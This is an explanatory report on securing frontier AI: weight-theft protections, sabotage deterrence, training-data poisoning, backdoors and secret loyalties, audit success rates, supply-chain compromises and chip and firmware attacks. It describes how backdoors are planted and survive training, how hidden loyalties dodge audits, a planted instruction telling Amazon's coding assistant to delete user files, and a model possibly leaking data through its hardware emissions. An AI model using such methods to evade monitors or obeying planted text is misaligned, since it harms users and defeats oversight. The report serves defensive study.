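All equipment on the sealed network would be in rooms built to an applicable subset of the US intelligence community's standards for protecting its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. People would enter through a small lobby with interlocking doors, so nobody could slip in behind a colleague. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside.

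Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and draws varying amounts of power, and a spy may be able to recover data from either. The rooms therefore need radio shielding and a conditioned power supply. The racks that hold protected models need another layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They add that an advanced model could vary the equipment's emissions on purpose to communicate with the outside.

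The draft sorts every job into five sensitivity levels by the access it gives. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and at the two highest levels the company also interviews them and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From level 3 upwards staff must report foreign contacts, and at level 5 they also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

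Only level 5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them at level 5, must also approve critical operations on the weights. Engineers can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Linwei Ding took files from Google by himself for about a year, and a two-person rule covering those files would have made that much harder. The rule is less effective against two employees who work together, or one who persuades an honest colleague to approve a request that looks harmless.

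### Accelerators that protect data from their host

An ordinary computer, called the host, sends data and programs to AI accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. An attacker who takes over the host can normally read the data the accelerators are processing. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware to block the rest of the machine, including its operating system, from the memory that holds the data.

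In the draft's version, the weights reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and does the calculation. It then encrypts whatever the host is allowed to receive before restoring access. Large models run on many accelerators at once, so the chips must also encrypt what they send each other, in case someone taps the cables between them.

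Whoever sends the weights needs evidence that a genuine, unaltered accelerator will receive them, which attestation provides. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. The sender releases the weights only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the approved version. The host can pass this evidence on but cannot forge it. However, someone who extracted a chip's key, or tampered with the chip before delivery, could produce valid evidence for a compromised device.

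The draft identifies several gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to do both itself. Commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so their guarantees do not cover an attacker who opens the case and probes the chip. Current products also do not stop a compromised host from requesting a series of permitted operations that together leak the data.

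Thiergart and colleagues see two possible solutions to this last problem. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, excludes the host's processor from the trusted part of the system and has firmware check that operations come in an approved order. Alternatively, a laboratory could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them can leak anything. This needs no help from the chip maker but may complicate the software. Closing the other gaps requires hardware changes made before a chip goes into production. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

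### The costs to research

Security this strict would slow research. A researcher who can now test an idea on a model's weights in an afternoon would have to write the code elsewhere and wait for others to test and sign it. A laboratory might accept this for one or two of its most dangerous models but not for everything it does, which is presumably why the draft lets each laboratory decide which models to protect.

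Training across several sites may become impossible, because the sites normally exchange large updates throughout the run and the draft requires any transfer above the cap to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could work with one exchange a day. If training can't work within these limits, a company with chips in five cities could train a protected model only on the chips in one building.

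Government methods for protecting secrets would also suit the industry poorly. Thiergart said in her talk that US clearance procedures are too slow for AI companies, that extreme compartmentalisation would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Many of the laboratories' technical staff are not US citizens. The draft's private vetting and remote offices are meant to work around these problems, but both make the system less secure than a closed government site.

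### What the draft leaves open

When a company vets its staff, it can use only the records it may lawfully obtain, so the authors say it may need government help to screen against the attacker they assume. They are also unsure how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws allow. The site's own security chief would certify that the building meets the standard, and the authors ask whether this offers any real assurance.

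The air gap also doesn't stop an attack that arrives in the training data. Laboratories would hold all outside data in a separate area while software screened it for material meant to corrupt a model, and people would review what the software flagged. But the authors consider the best available screening insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They advise laboratories to fund research into better methods, though they don't know whether it will succeed.

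The third major uncertainty is whether any long-distance link can resist attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. This will largely determine whether laboratories can train protected models across several sites.

### The proposal for a national sprint

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, thinks companies will not solve these problems alone. Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and competition discourages it from spending heavily on security.

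He proposes a two-to-three-year programme led by the White House. The government would pay for research on tamper-resistant hardware and on mathematical proofs that software is free of certain kinds of flaw. US intelligence agencies and military hackers would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days and physical break-ins, and the owners would have to fix the weaknesses the attackers found. The government would also build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale secure data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them.

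Nevo, like the Task Force, wants the tools to be ready without laboratories having to use them all immediately. This limits the early burden on research, and the pilots would show how much SL5 slows people down before anyone builds it at scale. The weakness is that a state already in the network could copy the weights before the laboratory switched the protection on, even if that took only six months.

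### Whether anything in daily use can withstand a state

There is a strong case that SL5 is unattainable for a model people use every day. Somebody has to load the weights, repair the servers and approve new code, and each of these tasks gives an attacker who can work for years a possible way in. The defence also has to work against every capable state. A defence with an 80% chance of holding for two years against one state would have about a 51% chance of holding against three that attacked independently (0.8³). Commercial pressure also tends to weaken strict rules, and a company that certifies itself can declare a cheaper measure equivalent to the one required.

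In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also consider protection against a superpower implausible. They say achieving it could take years of extreme focus and would drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

Thiergart concedes much of this. She calls SL5 "really, really hard" and says the work probably started about three years late, but she is sure that laboratories can at least make attacks far more expensive. That would help even if a determined state could still succeed. RAND says even leading states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so a laboratory that only such an operation could breach would face far fewer attacks. Delay also reduces what a thief gains, since stolen weights soon become outdated. SL5 is therefore better understood as a way to lower the chance of theft than as a guarantee against it, and a laboratory that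 got only halfway there would still benefit.

### The argument for staying vulnerable

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that near-perfect security at a laboratory would be dangerous. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate all the others, and if that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Either possibility would give its rivals good reason to stop the project.

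"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals could fairly easily sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. They could recruit an insider to corrupt the weights, make chips fail more often, attack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so covert sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary failure. Putting the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. A state that understood this would expect its bid to fail and would have little reason to make one. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

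In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might be more willing to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying large AI data centres. SL5 would make spying and quiet sabotage much harder, so a rival would have to guess how far a project had advanced and might assume the worst. A rival that decided to act would have fewer options short of missiles, and it might act before the protection was complete. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* therefore lists "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies for people who prefer this kind of deterrence to an American race for superintelligence.

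Thiergart also expects sabotage to become more tempting as AI takes over research, but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if sabotage at the critical moment could put the United States permanently behind, its laboratories must not be vulnerable.

### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful if rivals tied it to the riskiest methods, above all fully automated AI research, because a state could then avoid sabotage by choosing safer methods. The threat would also make a state spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend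 on research.

Another criticism is that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Wildeford rejects the framework in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney point out that a victim may not know who sabotaged it and that retaliation is less reliable than in the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is to stop a project in advance, so it does not depend on identifying the saboteur or on retaliation. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the strategy does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that uncertainty instead makes miscalculation more likely.

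Timing is also in dispute. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Their argument depends heavily on how long it would take, and nobody has seen fully automated AI research to measure its speed.

Delaney roughly estimates the chance that this kind of deterrence would work, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25%. These figures are one person's judgement, but if they are about right, a laboratory that stayed vulnerable for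 the sake of deterrence would be accepting a real risk of theft for a benefit that would probably not arrive.

The objection also has limits. SL5 would not stop a missile or protect the power station that supplies a data centre, so rivals would keep some means of sabotage, though these are the most violent ones. Hendrycks and colleagues still want laboratories to withstand well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. The two sides therefore agree on the next step for laboratories that have not securely reached SL3, but disagree about going much further.

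But stopping there may be difficult. A flaw that a laboratory leaves open to foreign spies is open to anyone else who finds it, and Nevo expects AI to give less capable attackers more and more of the skills they lack.

A laboratory might instead keep its weights secret while letting rivals check its work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative, to examine code on site and report only whether the project kept to agreed limits. Under the SL5 draft, an inspector could run in an enclave only after the laboratory had tested and signed the inspector's software, so the rival would need proof that the laboratory had not altered it. Attestation could in principle provide that proof, if both countries trusted the company that made the chips.

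## Tampering with training data, software and models

An attacker who cannot copy a laboratory's model may still be able to change it. Even an air-gapped laboratory has to bring in text, software and often other companies' models, which somebody may have altered long before they arrived. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Developers have a good chance of noticing sabotage because a sabotaged model usually does badly in ordinary performance tests, whereas a subverted model can pass the same tests and misbehave only in situations the attacker has chosen.

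### The points of entry

A model takes in outside material at every stage, from the first data collection to the latest update.

| Stage | What goes in | What a change could do | Why it may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Trillions of words of public text | Teach the model a false belief or a hidden behaviour | Nobody can read more than a tiny part of it |
| Purchased datasets | Examples from contractors or other models | Teach a hidden behaviour more directly | The buyer sees the examples but not how the supplier made them |
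| Human feedback | People's ratings of the model's answers | Reward subtly bad answers | Each rating looks like one person's opinion |
| Open-source packages | Free code that outsiders maintain | Steal passwords or interfere with training | The harmful lines arrive in a routine update |
| Build systems | Source code, which the system turns into a finished program | Add harmful code to a program whose source is clean | Reviewers read the source and rarely the finished program |
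| Downloaded models | Weights, sometimes with code in the same file | Run harmful code, or pass a backdoor on to new models | Nobody can read weights the way an engineer reads code |
| Updates | New weights or new standing instructions | Replace the approved model with an altered one | The altered model does equally well on the usual tests |

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, it learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns from much smaller sets of examples and ratings to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. An attacker can put text on the web but cannot control whether a laboratory collects it or whether it passes the filters. Post-training data gives an attacker more control. Most of it is private, so the attacker would normally need an insider at the laboratory or at a contractor, although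 a group with many user accounts could also try to skew the ratings. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that laboratories check this data less carefully because the laboratories think of poisoning as a threat from the open web.

They also report a case from outside the research laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety training. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case needs independent confirmation.

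### From a web comment to a training set

How much poisoned text would survive the journey from the web to a training set? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for comments under web pages. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced comments in the stored copies with test messages and ran the pages through the software that one open developer uses to prepare its data. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the messages, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. The chance that a message aimed at a random page reaches the training set is therefore

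0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The real number is probably higher, because their calculation treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, and moderators and spam filters would remove some of the messages. They did not test this by posting on live sites. They also found with the same method that advertisements are a poor route, because crawlers rarely save their text.

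### The 250-document experiment

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. The researchers tried to implant a harmless backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In this case, a certain phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then a few hundred random word fragments.

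Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained larger models on more text, usually about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through it at random. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

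The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the larger model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned data.

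The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the post-training of existing models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This does not show that 250 documents could give a model a complex hidden aim. To serve an attacker, a model would have to recognise suitable situations, choose an action that helps and otherwise behave normally, whereas the gibberish backdoor only requires it to associate one phrase with producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was small by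 the standards of a frontier laboratory.

### Whether backdoors survive further training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was poisoned to plant a backdoor. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and when the trigger appeared, the agents sometimes ran a command that gave an attacker control of the machine.

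How often this happened depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally on the victim's computer, such as a company's name in a file path, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. Counting 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce the 92.7% if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

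The attack also used far more poisoned documents than the earlier one, since 0.1% came to about 500,000. In the one training run where Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. They did not test the natural trigger with so few documents. An attacker may therefore need many more than 250 documents to implant a harmful action that lasts.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models almost never ran the command when a request had no trigger, and they scored within a point of clean models on standard benchmarks. Poisoned training data written as ordinary prose also worked better than imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out.

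The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, attack success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models that also suggests larger models are more vulnerable. But when Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, clean post-training removed more of the effect from larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of it, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Perhaps clean post-training easily overwrites a vague preference but doesn't affect the link between a trigger and a fixed command. Neither Hu's nor Graf's team trained a model above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to frontier models would be risky.

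Backdoors can also persist in models that control machines. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by a visible object, in a model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. The attack poisoned 1% of the training data. In simulation, the backdoor kept 84.0 to 89.6% of its original success rate after the model was retrained on clean data or its camera images were blurred or compressed. Part of the drop probably came from the robot performing slightly worse overall. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a drone that works normally in tests but refuses to attack anything bearing a particular marker. The buyer of such a drone could not count on a little extra training to remove the backdoor.

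### How a secret loyalty differs from a trigger

A simple backdoor connects one trigger to one response. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and the actions that serve them vary with the situation. Testers therefore can't look for a single trigger phrase or output. In the most advanced form, the model would need no trigger and would plan ahead to serve that person or group while avoiding detection. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. They are unsure whether poisoned web text could produce such a loyalty, since it may require precise control over later training.

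In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) created a much weaker version in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In about 70% of test conversations where a user expressed extreme views that could benefit a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. The models behaved normally in at least 97.5% of similar conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at least 99% of those about a different politician.

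Implanting the loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations, including many that taught the model when not to show it. Training the same 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000. This is the best direct evidence that a hidden aim is harder to implant than a trigger, though a more skilful attacker might need fewer examples. Lamerton and Roger also inserted the loyalty during post-training, which outsiders usually cannot access.

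### What auditors can find

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could discover the loyalty. The auditors had only "black-box" access, meaning they could give the model text and read its output but could not look at its weights. The researchers tried five standard techniques and varied what the auditors knew. The detection rate was 0% when auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still 0% when they also knew what kind of situation activated it. Once they knew which politician it served, the best technique, asking the model, succeeded in at most 17% of attempts.

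An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name. When it knew both the name and the situation, it drew out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of its attempts. But an untouched version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts, so a positive result could be a false alarm. An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation, but 1,000 people and 100 situations would make 100,000 combinations, each needing many conversations.

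Other kinds of hidden behaviour are easier to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model, could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue.

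Both figures are probably too high for a real audit of a well-hidden behaviour. The agent knew there was something to find, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in normal conversation. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might well find more.

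Many researchers are hopeful about "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne say these can often detect backdoors that talking to the model misses. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models, but they did worse overall than the best black-box tools. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods on their loyal models, so those methods may work better there.

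### Two compromises of AI software

Attackers can also tamper with the software around a model, which usually takes effect much faster than poisoning its data. In July 2025 an outsider added code to the public repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers install in their code editor, and Amazon's release process included it in an official version. Amazon later traced the breach to an access token in its build system's settings that had too many permissions. The code instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error prevented the code from running, and it replaced the version. Checking that the software came from Amazon would not have revealed the tampering, because Amazon had released it.

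The other case involved two models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. In February 2025 the software-security company ReversingLabs reported that their files contained hidden commands. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can include commands that a computer runs while loading the file. The hidden commands would have opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine. Hugging Face's scanner for dangerous commands missed them because the uploader had packed the files in an unusual way. Hugging Face removed the models after the report. ReversingLabs thought they were more likely a test of the technique than part of a real campaign. A laboratory that loaded such a file on a machine with access to its own models' weights could have them stolen, even if the downloaded model was normal.

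### What each defence misses

No single defence covers all these routes, because each one checks a different thing.

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded provenance | Data or code from an unknown or untrusted source | Poison on a page whose origin the record gives correctly |
| Signing | Changes made after the developer approved a file | Anything already wrong when the developer signed it |
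| Reproducible builds | Harmful code that a build system added | Harmful code in the source itself |
| Data screening | Poison that looks unusual or resembles known attacks | Poison that looks like normal text |
| Behavioural audits | Behaviour that appears in the tests | Behaviour whose trigger the testers never use |

A signed model, like a signed program, may still be harmful, because the signature does not show that its training was clean. But signing is the natural defence against someone who swaps the approved weights for a poisoned version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the model serving customers matches the approved one, using a fingerprint computed from its weights. This check does not work during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. The developer could save the weights, data and settings at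 each step, but for a frontier model this would take an impractical amount of storage.

In a reproducible build, two independent parties turn the same source code into a program and check that the results are identical. If one party's build system has added something, the results will differ. Training runs for a large model normally differ in small random ways, so even two runs that nobody has tampered with produce different weights. If engineers removed the randomness, two runs on the same poisoned data would still produce the same poisoned model, and comparing them would not reveal the poisoning.

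Data screening suffers from the sheer size of the training set. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and a filter catches a share *c* of them, the attacker has to supply

250 ÷ (1 − *c*)

documents. A filter that catches 99.9% raises the number to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would still be only 0.00029% of the training data for a model with 5 trillion parameters. A stricter filter would also throw away more good text. If it wrongly rejected 1% of such a training set, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens. This calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough at that size and for that purpose, which nobody has shown.

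Screening works better on small datasets where poison is common. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how suspicious 100 conversations from each of their training sets looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that received the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three that received the highest rating was. But poison was far rarer in the training data of the largest model in the 250-document experiment. At that share, only about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents of similar length would contain a poisoned document.

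Reading training data may not reveal that it has been poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which even a language model told exactly how the attack worked failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes data that looks harmless, and a second model trained on that data acquires the trait. This works only if both models are built from the same original model, so a laboratory should be especially careful with data written by its own models. An attacker could also tamper with the filter that screens training data before adding poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples from time to time to check that the filter still catches them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attacking software and training data together could do more damage than attacking either alone.

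Customers find tampering even harder to detect because they rarely see the training data. The US Department of Defense (2025) tells its organisations to protect the data of AI systems throughout their life cycle. Its guidance does not apply to systems already in operation, and it lets the organisations choose which of the listed measures are appropriate. A buyer could also have models from several developers check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest. This helps if the attacker has compromised only one developer, but it helps less if all of them trained on the same poisoned pages.

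Since nobody can be sure that a model is clean, Hu and colleagues consider monitoring its behaviour more practical. An agent can work in an isolated environment with few permissions, and software or a person can check risky commands before they run. These measures would stop their backdoor whatever the trigger was, because the agent still has to run the attacker's command. They would do much less against a coding model that wrote a subtle security flaw into a program, since the flaw could easily pass for an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned web text can implant that kind of behaviour.

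## Attacks on chips, factories and data centres

A laboratory can't replace the chips that run its models as quickly as it can delete suspicious data or replace a doctored program. Making an advanced chip takes months, and only a few companies in the world can carry out some of the steps. The finished chips need a data centre with a huge supply of electricity and cooling, and an enemy can attack that building with a drone as well as with software.

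### An AI chip from design to operation

An attacker would want something different at each stage of a chip's route from the designer to the data centre. Engineers first use specialised software to lay out the chip's billions of transistors. Lithography machines then use extreme ultraviolet light to print the layout onto silicon discs called wafers.

| Stage | What is at stake | Likely attack | Who else could take over |
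|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Designs of unreleased chips | Theft | Any of three main suppliers could replace another, slowly |
| Lithography | Plans of the machines, and their delivery | Theft or disruption | Nobody, because only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Fabrication | The factory's methods and output | Theft or disruption | Samsung and Intel could partly replace TSMC, after a redesign of the chip |
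| Packaging and memory | Scarce production capacity | Disruption | A few packaging firms and three makers of the memory |
| Server assembly | Boards awaiting delivery | Alteration | Several large manufacturers |
| Firmware | Control of every server that uses it | Alteration | A handful of suppliers, after much testing |
| Installation | Physical access to the equipment | Alteration | Many contractors |
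| Operation | Running models, and the power and cooling they need | Theft or disruption | Several cloud companies, if they have spare capacity |

A short stoppage at ASML or TSMC would be far more serious than a long one at a company that assembles servers, because other suppliers could not easily replace what ASML or TSMC makes. If a virus stopped one of a hundred equal suppliers, the others could probably make up the missing 1% of output, but customers of a sole supplier would have to wait, whatever they offered to pay.

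Concentration also means defenders have fewer companies to protect. Protecting perhaps a dozen would cover the hardest steps in making almost every frontier AI chip, and a government could share secret intelligence with a dozen companies much more easily than with a thousand. But each company has many suppliers, and an attack may get in through a machine or an engineer from any of them. Customers also have little power to demand better security. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the small number of hardware vendors weakens buyers' bargaining position.

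### The theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

TSMC's most advanced chipmaking process is its 2-nanometre process. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, which Fortune (2025) describes as one of the world's biggest suppliers of chipmaking tools. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential technical information, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak* (2026). Prosecutors said his side used the information to improve etching equipment, which removes unwanted material from a wafer, so that it would meet the requirements of the new production lines.

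On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison under a law that treats such secrets as a matter of national security. Three TSMC engineers received six, three and two years, and another Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended 10-month sentence, Taiwan News reports. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years. The ruling could be appealed (Taipei Times, 2026).

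Chen's motive was to get TSMC to buy more equipment from his new employer, a toolmaker that could not have started making rival chips with what he obtained. But a foreign intelligence service could use the same approach, and would probably be more careful.

The method is also hard to stop with software. Chen photographed and copied the secrets, according to Courthouse News. Photographing a screen sends nothing over the company's network, so a system designed to detect large file transfers won't detect it. Software can still detect when an engineer opens documents unrelated to the job. TSMC said in 2025 that its routine monitoring had revealed unauthorised activity, which suggests that this kind of defence can work, though in this case the secrets had already left before the activity was detected.

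### Attacks that stopped production

In August 2018 a variant of WannaCry, a program that spreads between computers by itself, stopped machines at several TSMC factories for up to three days. Nobody had targeted TSMC, which said its staff had connected a new tool to the network without first scanning it for viruses. The company initially expected to lose about 3% of the quarter's revenue, or roughly $250 million, and later recorded a loss of about NT$2.6 billion (roughly $85 million).

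In February 2023, criminals attacked MKS Instruments, an American company that makes parts for chipmaking tools, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. MKS suspended work at some plants and warned that the attack would cut its revenue for the quarter by at least $200 million. Applied Materials, a much larger toolmaker, then said that an attack on an unnamed supplier would cost it $250 million in sales. Some of these sales were probably delayed rather than lost, but the case shows that an attack on a firm little known outside the industry can hold up the production of tools for the whole industry.

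### Why factories patch slowly

WannaCry reached TSMC 17 months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the worm exploits. An AI system that found such flaws and wrote patches would therefore not have prevented the stoppage unless someone had also installed the patch on the factory's machines.

Automated patching suits office servers because they are easy to test and restore. A company can try an update on a copy of the server, switch users to another machine during the installation, and return to the old version if something breaks. A factory tool may cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so nobody keeps a spare for testing updates. The toolmaker controls the software and may refuse to support a machine the customer has altered. Even a small change in timing could spoil wafers, and engineers might discover this only weeks later, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps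 over about three months.

Suppose that stopping a production line for a patch costs $2 million and that an infection would cost $85 million. The patch is worth installing if it lowers the chance of infection by more than

2 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

A patch for a flaw that criminals are already using might well justify interrupting production, but patches for most of the flaws an AI system reports would not. Finding flaws faster therefore helps a factory much less than it helps an office, unless the toolmaker tests the patches and saves them for scheduled maintenance. Until then, the factory can protect vulnerable machines without changing their software by keeping them on separate networks, scanning equipment before connecting it, and having an AI system watch the traffic for anything unusual.

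### Backdoors, firmware and management controllers

An attacker who wants lasting control of AI hardware can alter the chip or the firmware, or exploit a flaw in the baseboard management controller. This controller is a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, even when the rest of it is off.

| | Difficulty | Reach | Chance of detection | Public evidence |
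|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware backdoor | Very high: the attacker needs access to the design or the factory, long before delivery | Potentially every copy of the chip | Very low | Working examples in research, but no confirmed case in an AI chip |
| Altered firmware | High: the attacker needs the supplier's signing key, a flaw in the check or access to the machine | One server, or all that install a doctored update | Moderate, if somebody compares it with the approved version | Real attacks on ordinary computers |
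| Flaw in a management controller | Lower: the attacker may only need to reach the network that administrators use | Every reachable server with the same flaw | Moderate for known flaws, low for a zero-day | Real attacks on servers |

In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan made a processor with a tiny added circuit that slowly stored electric charge when a program behaved in an unusual way. Once the circuit was charged, it gave the program full control of the processor. Ordinary factory tests check whether a chip does what it should, so they are unlikely to trigger such a circuit. But the attacker has to decide what the backdoor will do years before anyone uses the chip, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

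The evidence for tampering after manufacture is mixed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed surveillance tools, so states can do this. Bloomberg claimed in 2018 that Chinese agents had added spy chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

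Firmware is a more practical target because an attacker can change it after delivery. Altered firmware can survive even if the software is completely reinstalled or the disk is replaced. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, malicious code that hackers had written into the start-up firmware of a victim's computer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes firmware attacks as among the most significant threats to AI data centres.

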